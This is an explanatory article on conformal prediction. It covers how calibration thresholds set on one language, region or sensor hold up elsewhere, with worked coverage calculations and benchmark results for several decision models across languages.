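# Conformal Prediction Across Languages, Regions and Sensors: When Calibration Data from Elsewhere Give Valid Coverage

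## What does conformal calibration promise, and what does it assume?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the true answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. The method may return two or three labels where a classifier would normally return one, and it returns an interval where a regression model would return a number. The probability that the set or interval contains the true answer is its coverage. Statisticians write the target coverage as 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%.

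Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, credit Vladimir Vovk and colleagues with pioneering conformal prediction in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, counts 16 computer-science preprints containing the term in 2018 and 224 in 2023. The method is attractive because it works with any model, needs no retraining, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution.

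Conformal calibration assumes that the labelled examples resemble the cases on which people will use the model. This is easy to arrange within one data set, but much harder when the labelled examples are in English and the users write in Yoruba, or when the field measurements come from one well-surveyed region and the map covers a continent.

### Split conformal prediction

Practitioners mostly use split conformal prediction, which uses separate data for training and for setting the error rate. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it roughly as follows.

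1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data, then freeze it.
2. Take n further labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration set. For each one, compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up". This score is the threshold.
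4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate answer, and keep each candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold.

For classification, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) scores a label as one minus the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model sorts news articles by topic and the score threshold is 0.85. A topic then enters the prediction set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. An article with 0.70 for politics, 0.20 for economics and 0.10 for sport gets the set {politics, economics}. An article with 0.96 for sport gets {sport}.

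For regression, the usual score is the absolute error. Suppose a model estimates forest height from satellite images, and the threshold is 4 metres. A prediction of 18 metres becomes the interval from 14 to 22 metres. Every interval is 8 metres wide, so if the errors are much larger in tall forest than in short forest, the intervals will be too narrow for tall forest and too wide for short forest. A common remedy is to divide the absolute error by an estimate of the noise at that input, so that the intervals widen where the model is less accurate.

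The coverage guarantee holds whatever score is used, but the choice of score strongly affects how useful the sets are. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the score were random noise, the sets would be random samples of the possible labels, large enough to reach 90% coverage but useless.

### Exchangeability and the rank argument

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Informally, someone who saw all the examples in a shuffled list could not tell which one was new.

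The more familiar assumption in statistics is that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is a separate draw from one fixed population. Data that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be i.i.d. If someone draws parcels of land at random from a finite register without putting them back, each draw changes what remains for the next, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because every order is equally likely. The textbook example is Pólya's urn, which holds marbles of two colours. Whoever draws a marble puts it back along with another of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely next time, but the draws are exchangeable because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many marbles of each colour it contains.

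Exchangeable data points can depend on each other in some ways, but they must all have the same distribution. A calibration set of English reviews and a new review in Yoruba are therefore not exchangeable.

The condition applies to the n calibration examples and the new example, given the frozen model, so the training data can come from somewhere else. A model trained only on English text still yields valid sets for Yoruba if the calibration examples are a random sample of the Yoruba text people will use it on, though the sets may be large.

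To prove this, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new example, computed with its true answer. Because the model is frozen, the same fixed function produces all n + 1 scores, so exchangeable examples give exchangeable scores. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. All (n + 1)! orderings are then equally likely, and n! of them put the new score at any given rank, so it has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank from 1 to n + 1.

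The true answer enters the prediction set when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1 scores. Adding up k ranks gives

coverage = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1) to coverage, so coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is very close to the target when the calibration set is large. If scores can tie, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not. Tibshirani and colleagues note that breaking ties at random restores the upper bound.

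With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 90, so k = 90 and the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. The new score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places, and 90 of them put the true answer in the set, so coverage is exactly 90%.

The "+ 1" matters when calibration data are scarce. With ten examples, the ordinary 90th percentile is the ninth smallest score, which would give coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives k = 10 and coverage of 10/11, or 91%. With eight examples, the formula gives k = 9, but there are only eight scores. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity and return every possible answer, which is valid but uninformative. For the threshold to be finite, a 90% target needs at least nine calibration examples and a 99% target needs at least 99.

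This argument requires only that the orderings be equally likely, so it holds for any model and any population distribution. If new examples come from a population where the model makes larger errors, their scores tend to fall in the top ranks, and coverage is lower than k/(n + 1).

### Coverage with one calibration set

The 90% is an average over, among other things, possible draws of the calibration set. A team that deploys a model usually computes one threshold from one calibration set and may then use it for months. That threshold has a fixed coverage, which may be 93% or 86% depending on which examples happened to be drawn for calibration.

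The spread in coverage has an exact formula when the examples are i.i.d. and the scores are continuous. Let F(t) be the share of the population with a score of at most t, so a threshold of t has coverage F(t). The values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these values, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1) and a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

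For n = 99 and α = 0.1, true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03. About 6% of calibration sets of that size give true coverage below 85%. Measuring coverage on a small test sample adds more noise, so the coverage observed on 100 fresh examples has a standard deviation of about 0.042.

Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated how many calibration examples are needed to keep coverage close to its target. At a 90% target, 128 examples are enough to put the true coverage within five percentage points of the target with probability 95%. Getting within one point requires 3,448 examples, and getting within half a point requires 13,821. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 as a rule of thumb, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

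Users who want coverage to hold for most calibration sets, not just on average, can set a target higher than the coverage they need. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) lowers α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) before computing the threshold, so that true coverage is at least the original 1 − α in all but a fraction δ of calibration draws. With 1,000 calibration examples, a goal of 90% and δ = 0.05, this means running the method at 93.9%. That adjustment is larger than necessary, since a calculation directly from the Beta distribution shows that a setting of about 91.5% is enough.

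These results require slightly stronger assumptions than the rank argument. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the Beta formula for i.i.d. data and warn that the calibration scores may not concentrate around the population's quantiles if the data are only exchangeable. Marques obtains the same distribution for exchangeable data when the sequence of future cases is infinite, no scores tie, and coverage is defined as the long-run share of prediction sets that contain the true value.

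### Marginal, group-conditional and pointwise coverage

The guarantee is also an average over the population. The rank argument establishes only this average, called marginal coverage. For example, a stream of messages might be 90% English and 10% Swahili, with a calibration set sampled at random from the same stream. The data are exchangeable, so the theorem holds, but coverage could still be 95% in English and 45% in Swahili, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that errs for 10% of men and no women, where neither group has much reason to accept 5% as its error rate.

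Group-conditional coverage is a stronger guarantee that requires coverage of at least 1 − α within each named group, such as each language or region. Under exchangeability, it can be achieved by computing each group's threshold from that group's calibration examples alone, provided each group has enough of them.

Pointwise coverage is stronger still, requiring coverage of at least 1 − α at every input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate how this differs from marginal coverage with a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor whose predictions have 95% marginal coverage might be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the predictions for older patients are right often enough to keep the average at 95%. A patient would rather have a guarantee that holds for people of the same age, history and symptoms.

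Without further assumptions, no method can offer a useful guarantee of pointwise coverage, meaning coverage at each individual input. Vovk proved a version of this result, building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. It applies to inputs with zero probability of occurring twice, such as continuous measurements. Any method with pointwise coverage for every possible distribution must, at almost every such input, include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. With ten labels and a 90% target, the set contains at least nine labels on average. For regression, the set has infinite length with probability at least 90%. Ignoring the data and returning every possible answer 90% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, would do as well.

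The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any input x, any answer y, and a second population that matches the real one except that a tiny fraction ε of its cases are exactly the pair (x, y). In the second population the answer at x is always y, so a method with pointwise coverage must include y at x with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n examples contains the added pair with probability at most nε, so for small enough ε, samples from the two populations look the same. The method must therefore include y at x with probability at least 1 − α in the real population too. Since y could be any answer, this holds for every answer.

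The theorem does not strictly apply to text, because there are only finitely many sentences of a given length. But the practical difficulty is much the same. A particular sentence almost never appears twice, so the calibration set contains no evidence about how the model performs on it.

Further assumptions can recover some coverage for individual cases. If the relation between inputs and answers is smooth, for example, nearby cases are informative, and some methods have pointwise coverage that approaches the target as the sample grows. Barber and colleagues instead kept the freedom from assumptions and required coverage only on every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Running the ordinary method at 1 − αδ trivially achieves this. For 95% coverage on every subgroup of at least a tenth of the population, that means 99.5% intervals for everybody. They proved that no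 method does essentially better. The requirement is so demanding because the subgroups include arbitrary collections of cases with nothing in common. Naming a limited list of groups beforehand avoids this problem, which is why languages and regions are workable units for a guarantee and single sentences or pixels are not.

### Calibrated probabilities are something else

The word "calibration" has another meaning in machine learning. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the articles that it gives an 80% chance of being about politics should be about politics. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* describes many language systems as poorly calibrated in this sense.

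Conformal calibration leaves the probabilities as they are and only finds a cut-off. If an overconfident classifier often gives the true label a probability as low as 0.03, the threshold might come out at 0.98, and every label with a probability of at least 0.02 would enter the set. The sets would have valid marginal coverage, but labels given a probability of 0.02 would still not be correct 2% of the time.

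Conformal calibration would be unnecessary if a model gave the exact probability of every label at every input. One could add labels, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reached 90%, and the resulting set would have pointwise coverage without a calibration set. Matching observed frequencies on average is a weaker property, because a model that ignored its input and always reported the overall share of each topic would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about any particular article.

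A 90% guarantee describes how often the procedure's sets contain the truth over many cases, though people often mistake it for the chance that a particular set does. Sets with a single label might be right 98% of the time and sets with five labels 75% of the time, and the guarantee would still hold if the average over all cases were at least 90%.

### Why the calibration data come from somewhere else

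Teams usually take the labelled data they already have and split it at random, using one part for training and the other for calibration. The random split makes the calibration examples exchangeable with the rest of the data set and with new cases from the population it represents. The 90% coverage guarantee is specific to that population.

Labelled data are most plentiful where labelling is cheap and where someone has already paid for it. For text, that usually means English, which has the most benchmarks and many annotators. For models that use satellite images, the labels come from people or instruments on the ground, such as crop surveyors and air-quality stations. These labels cluster near cities and roads, and in countries that fund regular surveys. They also tend to be tied to one instrument, because someone has matched each ground measurement to an image from a particular satellite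 on a particular date, so a newly launched sensor starts without any matched labels.

The calibration sizes above give developers another reason to reuse the English threshold. At 1,000 examples per language, a product that serves 50 languages needs 50,000 labels held out from training, but only 1,000 if it reuses the English threshold for every language. Many of the 50 languages have few trained annotators, so each label is also likely to cost more.

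Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) observe in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that exchangeability often fails in deployment. The software gives no warning when this happens, and a threshold calibrated on English reviews or an older sensor's images will still produce normal-looking sets and intervals for Yoruba text or a new sensor's images. Their coverage can be checked only with labelled examples from the new setting.

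## How does coverage fail when the target data differ from the calibration data?

A conformal threshold is a cutoff on the nonconformity score. The source is the population that supplied the calibration data, and the target is the population on which people use the model. A difference between the two can affect coverage only by changing how often the true answer's score falls below the threshold. Correia and Louizos (2025) point out in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that this holds for every type of shift.

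### Coverage depends on the scores

Let F_S(t) be the share of source cases whose true answer has a score of at most t, and let F_T(t) be the same share in the target. With plenty of source data, calibration finds the threshold t at which F_S(t) = 1 − α. On the target, that threshold gives

coverage = F_T(t).

With few calibration examples, coverage is the average of F_T(t) over the thresholds that different calibration sets would give.

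The inputs do not appear in this formula. If a crop classifier ignores image brightness, making the target images brighter changes neither the scores nor the coverage. Barber and colleagues make this point about drift in features that are irrelevant to the prediction.

Suppose a forest-height model has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre in the source data. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 1.645 metres, because 90% of absolute errors fall below it. If the standard deviation is 1.5 metres in the target data, that threshold is only 1.1 standard deviations from zero, and coverage falls to about 73%. Raising the nominal coverage to 99% does not solve the problem, because actual coverage in the target data would be about 91%, which makes the error rate almost nine times the nominal 1%.

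Calibrating on the harder forest instead gives a threshold of 2.47 metres, which covers about 98.6% of cases in the easier one. The coverage is valid, but the intervals are 50% wider than they need to be. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will cause under-coverage or over-coverage. Coverage tends to fall when the answers become noisier and rise when they become less noisy.

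Real shifts can be about as large as the one in this example. Barber and colleagues used data from US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic presidential vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in all other US counties. They used a version of conformal prediction that fits and calibrates the model on the same data. Their 90% intervals contained the true value in only 74.3% of those counties.

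### How much coverage can a shift cost?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. "The score is at most t" is one such event, so F_T(t) cannot be lower than F_S(t) by more than the distance d between the two score distributions. This is true at every threshold, and therefore also on average over calibration sets, which gives

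target coverage ≥ 1 − α − d.

In the forest example, the source and target densities of the absolute errors cross at 1.21 metres. About 77.3% of source errors and 57.9% of target errors are smaller than that, so d is about 0.19. The bound guarantees at least 71% coverage, and the actual coverage is 73%.

The bound is this close because the 90% threshold is fairly near the point where the two densities cross. With a 99% target, the bound guarantees only 80% coverage, although true coverage is 91%. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) criticise total variation for ignoring where two score distributions differ, in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*. If the target's low scores all differed from the source's but stayed below the threshold, the distance could be as large as 0.9 without any loss of coverage. Xu and colleagues start from the Kolmogorov distance,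 the largest gap between F_S(t) and F_T(t) at any t, which also bounds the coverage loss and is never larger than the total variation distance. In the forest example the two distances are equal because the densities cross only once.

Barber and colleagues proved a more general bound, which allows each calibration example to have its own distribution and the examples to depend on each other. Let R be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new example last, and let Rⁱ be the same list after the new example has changed places with calibration example i. For ordinary split conformal prediction, with d_TV for total variation distance,

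coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d_TV(R, R¹) + … + d_TV(R, Rⁿ)]/(n + 1).

If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution of the list unchanged, so every term is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the examples are independent, each term is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the i-th calibration score and the new score. The factor of two appears because a swap affects two positions in the list.

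Applied this way to the forest example, the general bound guarantees only 55% coverage, less than the simple bound does. It is more useful when some calibration examples resemble the target. If three quarters of them came from the target forest, their terms would be zero and the bound would rise to 81%. Barber and colleagues also show that, if no two scores tie, any excess of coverage over 1 − α is less than 1/(n + 1) plus the same sum of distances divided by n + 1. Slight violations of exchangeability can therefore cause only slight over-coverage or under-coverage.

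Conformal prediction can lose little coverage even when a long data set is clearly non-exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give the example of a sequence of yes/no answers in which "yes" has probability 0.5 + ε at even positions and 0.5 − ε at odd ones. The pattern is detectable with enough data, but the loss of coverage is at most 4ε, or four percentage points when ε is 0.01.

Both bounds also hold when the distance is between whole examples, including their inputs, rather than between scores. But this distance is useless for a change of language, because English and Yoruba texts hardly ever coincide, so the distance is about 1 and the guaranteed coverage is zero. The distance between the scores may be much smaller, but measuring it directly requires labelled Yoruba examples.

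### Pooled calibration data can hide a badly covered group

Teams often calibrate on data from many languages or regions at once. Suppose group g supplies a share π_g of the calibration pool, and F_g(t) is the share of its cases with a score of at most t. The share for the whole pool is then

F_pool(t) = π₁F₁(t) + π₂F₂(t) + … + π_G F_G(t).

Calibration sets t so that the left side equals 1 − α. On the right, F_g(t) is the coverage of group g at that pooled threshold. The weighted average of the group coverages is therefore 1 − α, as in the earlier example of English and Swahili messages.

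If a language supplies 3% of the pool and has 77.5% coverage, the other languages need to average only 90.4% for pooled coverage to be 90%. Even if that language had zero coverage, the others would need to average only 92.8%. In general, when a group makes up a fraction π of the pool, its shortfall from the target raises the average coverage needed from the other groups by π/(1 − π) times the shortfall, which is very little when π is small.

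A small group also has little influence on the threshold. In the forest example, a threshold calibrated on the easy forest alone gives 72.7% coverage in the hard forest. If 3% of a pooled calibration set comes from the hard forest, coverage there rises only to 73.4%. If half comes from the hard forest, coverage is about 84% there and about 96% in the easy forest.

Average coverage also depends on the pool's mixture, as Yang and Jin (2026) note in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*. If the language with 77.5% coverage grew from 3% to 30% of the messages a system receives, overall coverage would fall to about 86.5%, even if nothing changed within any language.

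### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of input x and answer y has changed. That distribution can be split as P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y).

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the distribution of the answer given the input, P(y|x). Coverage at each input stays the same, but average coverage can change because some inputs become more common and others rarer. If the threshold gave 90% coverage at every input, the average would remain 90% after the shift. Coverage usually varies between inputs, however, and the average falls when hard inputs, which are covered less often, become more common.

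Tibshirani and colleagues created a pure covariate shift in a dataset of noise measurements from NASA wing sections. They resampled the test cases to make certain inputs more common, keeping each case's measured noise level unchanged. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary 90% intervals averaged 90.2% coverage on the original test cases and 82.2% on the resampled ones.

Label shift changes how common each answer is, P(y), but not the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x|y). Overall coverage is then the average of the coverage for each answer, weighted by P(y). Suppose a threshold covers 70% of complaints and 95% of compliments. Overall coverage is 90% if a fifth of the messages are complaints, but falls to 80% if three fifths are.

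Under concept shift, P(y|x) differs between source and target, so the same input has different answers, or the same answers with different probabilities. Coverage can then change even at inputs that are equally common in both.

These categories overlap. Suppose a certain message is twice as likely among complaints as among compliments. If half of all messages are complaints and the rest are compliments, the message has a two-thirds chance of being a complaint. If only a fifth are complaints, the chance falls to one third. This label shift changes P(y|x), so it is also a restricted kind of concept shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues single out covariate and label shift because the ratio of target to source probabilities depends only on x under covariate shift and only on y under label shift, which makes it feasible to estimate the ratio and reweight the calibration data.

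### Changes of language

Covariate shift requires P(y|x) to be the same in source and target. An English data set cannot establish this for Yoruba, even though the task is the same, because it contains no information about the answers to Yoruba sentences. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when one population contains inputs outside the range of the other. They propose pairing source inputs with nearby target inputs and comparing the answers within each pair. This gives a definite value, but the value depends on how distance between inputs is measured.

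*XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), a benchmark in 122 languages, includes a data set of the same texts translated for 38 locales, with three local annotators rating each item. The local toxicity rating differed from the English rating of the same item in 4,016 of 7,400 pairs (54%). Across all eight of the data set's rating scales, 22% of the ratings differed. Some of these differences are noise, because each item has only three annotators per locale and a one-step difference on a scale counts as a disagreement.

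Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, more carefully separated cultural differences from chance disagreement between annotators, using only English posts. Annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether the same 1,580 posts were hate speech, with five annotators per post in each country. The majority verdicts of all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. Singapore and South Africa disagreed most, on 26%. To measure how much disagreement would arise by chance, Lee and colleagues repeatedly divided the annotators into random groups. Agreement between countries was on average 2.58 standard deviations lower than agreement between the random groups.

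This is concept shift without covariate shift, because the posts are identical. A model that sees only the text returns the same prediction set for a post in both countries, so coverage can differ only on posts where the verdicts differ. A threshold with 90% coverage across all these posts under Singaporean labels therefore has at least 64% coverage under South African labels.

The mix of answers also varies between languages. In the benchmark *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which collects emotional responses from speakers of different languages, the Japanese text items include 326 "embarrassment" labels, against an average of 206.6 across languages. The paper suggests that cultural norms are the likely cause. If Japanese annotators feel embarrassment at situations that others find merely funny, the difference is a concept shift, even though it looks like label shift in the counts.

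Coverage can fall even when the labels are the same in every language. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, uses the same label for all translations of an item. Šuppa and Kopčan still found that prediction sets calibrated on English had lower coverage in other languages for most of the models they tested. A model may handle a translation less well and give the correct label a lower probability, which raises the label's nonconformity score and can exclude it from the set.

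### Changes of region

Regions are easier to compare than languages when the inputs are variables such as age and income, whose values overlap from place to place. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers an employment model trained in West Virginia and applied in Maryland. The method finds a population of inputs common to both states, compares the model's errors on that population under each state's labels, and attributes the difference to a shift in P(y|x). It attributes the rest of the change in performance to a shift in the inputs.

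*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) reports a similar analysis, in which the main cause of the performance drop depended on the shift. A model that predicted who had insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% accurate in Louisiana, mainly because P(y|x) differed. Income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states. A hospital-readmission model performed worse on heart-failure patients than on general patients, mainly because of covariate shift. Both analyses concern model performance, not conformal coverage, but a larger error usually means a higher nonconformity score.

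If the cost of living is the explanation, the concept shift comes from a missing input. The same income buys less in one state than in another, so people with equal incomes behave differently. If the model also received the local cost of living, the relation between inputs and answers might be the same in both states, and the remaining difference would be a covariate shift. Whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift depends partly on which inputs the model receives.

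*Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning* (2021), a study of anti-poverty programmes, describes a cash-transfer experiment open only to households with thatched roofs. Households that received money had a reason to replace the thatch, since a new roof showed the experimenters that they had spent the money well. They improved their roofs by more than their gain in wealth would explain, so a model that had learned the usual relation between roofs and wealth would overestimate their wealth. The study avoided this problem by using only building size. This is another case where a shift does no harm because the model ignores the feature that changed.

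### Changes of sensor

A new sensor can change P(y|x) even though the crops and forests stay the same. Suppose a vegetation index of 0.6 usually meant maize on the old satellite, and the new one reads 0.1 higher everywhere. A reading of 0.6 now comes from fields that used to read 0.5, which may be mostly soybean. Reweighting the old calibration data would not help, because they would still pair 0.6 with maize, which is now usually wrong. Subtracting 0.1 from each new reading would solve the problem, if someone knew the offset.

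Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyse this kind of change. They assume that the proportion of each label stays the same while the inputs with that label change, which is neither covariate shift nor label shift. In one experiment, they altered the appearance of photographs from ten classes and added noise, but kept the labels. With a coverage target of 80%, prediction sets calibrated on the original photographs contained the correct label for 75.9% of mildly altered photographs, 51.5% at a medium level and 30.0% at the strongest level shown. Calibrating on equally altered photographs restored 80% coverage, but at the strongest level the sets contained about five of the ten labels on average, because the noise had destroyed much of the information in the images.

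### Why most real shifts are mixed

Pure covariate shift requires the inputs to capture everything that affects the answer and differs between source and target, while pure label shift requires each class to look the same in both places. A move to another country rarely satisfies either condition. Crops, field sizes, building materials and surveyors' definitions may differ, and the images may come from another year or satellite. Xu and colleagues observe that joint shifts, in which the inputs and their relation to the answers can both change, are more common in practice than the pure covariate shift that most methods assume.

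The combined effect of several shifts may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The benchmark *WILDS* (2020) includes a task of identifying land use from satellite images. Models tested on this task performed equally well across world regions until the test images also came from a different period than the training images. Testing across regions with only images from the training years would have missed the problem.

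## Does a threshold calibrated on English cover other languages?

A threshold calibrated on English gives close to the intended coverage in other languages on some tasks but falls far short on other tasks. The most detailed evidence comes from two 2026 studies of typed decision models, which suit conformal prediction because they return a probability for every possible answer.

### Typed decision models

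A typed decision model takes an input, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing text. The answers can be named options, yes and no, or the levels of a scale. TypeSafe AI offered the first such model, Jev, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have since released their own. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) covers 37 public data sets and over 200 language varieties.

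Most applications apply a confidence threshold to these probabilities instead of building prediction sets. The system acts on the model's top answer only if its probability is at least the threshold, such as 0.9, and otherwise passes the request to a person. The admitted share is the share of requests that the system answers by itself. It differs from coverage, which concerns prediction sets and counts every request. For example, a system might admit few Swahili requests but answer nearly all of those correctly, in which case Swahili speakers would get slower service but not more wrong answers.

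*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "coverage" to mean the share of answers that pass the confidence threshold. In one example, a user asks Siri for the time. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, chose the correct option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but assigned it probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would answer only the English speaker.

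### English prediction sets in other languages

Šuppa and Kopčan calibrated prediction sets on English and used the same calibration for eleven other languages. They used two data sets, XNLI and MASSIVE. In XNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MASSIVE, it has to match a request to a voice assistant with one of 60 intents, such as setting an alarm.

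For each data set, they used 250 English examples to rescale the model's probabilities and another 250 as the calibration set. The nonconformity score was one minus the probability of the true answer, and the target was 90% coverage. They then tested the prediction sets on 500 examples per language.

The table shows coverage, with the average number of answers per set in brackets. The languages with much web text are German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, each with at least 4.2% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Those with little web text are Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, each with at most 0.36%.

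| Model | XNLI, English | XNLI, much web text | XNLI, little web text | MASSIVE, English | MASSIVE, much web text | MASSIVE, little web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 92% (1.06) | 81% (1.07) | 73% (1.03) | 94% (1.86) | 93% (2.00) | 88% (2.38) |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 91% (0.96) | 83% (0.95) | 75% (0.90) | 93% (1.20) | 92% (1.23) | 87% (1.27) |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 92% (0.99) | 82% (0.97) | 74% (0.93) | 94% (1.40) | 93% (1.51) | 87% (1.72) |
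| Mercury (Inception) | 91% (1.02) | 82% (1.03) | 76% (1.04) | 95% (1.94) | 93% (1.99) | 90% (2.76) |
| Kev-4B | 90% (1.04) | 80% (1.04) | 65% (1.07) | 94% (2.51) | 91% (2.76) | 80% (3.76) |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 92% (1.04) | 81% (1.06) | 70% (1.09) | 94% (1.16) | 91% (1.16) | 86% (1.23) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93% (1.46) | 86% (1.52) | 85% (1.67) | 90% (2.07) | 89% (2.12) | 86% (2.41) |
| Solar (Upstage) | 91% (1.38) | 83% (1.44) | 73% (1.49) | – | – | – |

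On XNLI, the first six models' prediction sets contained the true answer in 90–92% of cases in English, 80–83% in languages with much web text and 65–76% in those with little (Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu). The sets were about the same size across languages, so a user could not have noticed the lower coverage from the output.

GPT-6 Luna's coverage stayed at 85–86% outside English because it returned larger sets. Solar's coverage fell to 73%, even though its sets contained almost as many answers as Luna's.

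On MASSIVE, coverage was 89–93% in languages with much web text and 80–90% in those with little. The prediction sets also grew, most for Kev-4B, from 2.5 intents in English to 3.8 in the languages with little web text. Solar could not be tested on MASSIVE because it accepts at most 26 options.

Šuppa and Kopčan later applied the same thresholds to new XNLI items. For the first six models, coverage in the four languages with little web text was 65–75%, almost the same as before.

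### Why coverage falls

With this nonconformity score, the true answer enters the set only if its probability reaches a fixed cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.40, and for some English sentence pair the model gives the true answer, "follows", a probability of 0.85. With the Hindi translation, the true answer can drop out of the set in two ways:

- The model prefers a wrong answer. It gives "neither" 0.70 and "follows" 0.25, so the set is {neither}.
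- The model is still right but less sure. It gives "follows" 0.38 and the other two answers 0.31 each. No answer reaches the cutoff, so the set is empty.

Some of pplx-decider's XNLI sets must have been empty, since the sets averaged fewer than one answer. The probabilities of the three answers add up to one, so at least one is always a third or more. The cutoff must therefore have been above a third to exclude all three.

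A lower cutoff makes both kinds of failure less likely. At 0.20, one of the two Hindi sets above would be {neither, follows} and the other would contain all three answers. A low cutoff is probably why Luna kept more of its coverage. Luna was one of the weaker models on XNLI, so it needed a low cutoff to reach 90% coverage in English, and that cutoff also included more true answers in other languages. But by the same reasoning, Solar should have done better, so the low cutoff cannot be the whole explanation.

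Sets also grow when a model becomes less confident and spreads its probability over more answers. This can make up for some of the lost accuracy, but only if confidence falls too. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured accuracy and confidence (the probability of the top answer) in 25 typed decision models, comparing 13 languages with English on the same items. On XNLI, accuracy fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 4.0. On MASSIVE, accuracy fell by 5.5 points and confidence by 3.1.

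Models were therefore wrong more often on translated XNLI items but almost as confident as before. This would explain why Šuppa and Kopčan's XNLI prediction sets missed more true answers without getting larger. On MASSIVE, accuracy fell less and confidence tracked it more closely.

### Other explanations for the results

Coverage on MASSIVE also had more room to fall before missing the 90% target, because six of the seven models had 93–95% coverage in English. With 250 calibration examples, coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points between calibration sets. All the models used the same examples, so a slightly difficult set could have raised coverage for most of them at once. But variation between calibration sets is far too small to explain the XNLI results, where coverage for the first six models was 15–25 points lower in the languages with little web text than in English.

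Translation quality is harder to rule out. An XNLI translator may have obscured the relation between the two sentences, so that the English label no longer fits. Du and colleagues tested models on the same XNLI items in English, in the original human translation, and in a new translation by a language model. Average accuracy was 91.2% in English, 81.2% on the human translations and 87.1% on the machine translations, so the new translations recovered more than half of the loss.

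Du and colleagues found higher accuracy on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons across XNLI and a reading test, but the difference was statistically significant in only 12. They had only 100 items per language and data set. They think machine translations are easier for the models because they stay closer to the English wording. If so, a benchmark built from machine translations could make an English threshold look safer than it would be for text that people write.

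Šuppa and Kopčan kept the question and answer options in English throughout, as a developer with users in many countries might. To measure the effect, they had a language model translate the question and options into eight languages. On XNLI, translation made the models' probabilities slightly worse, mainly in languages with little web text. On MASSIVE, the probabilities hardly changed as long as the options kept their English identifiers. The English instructions are therefore unlikely to have caused the loss of coverage, and may have made it look smaller.

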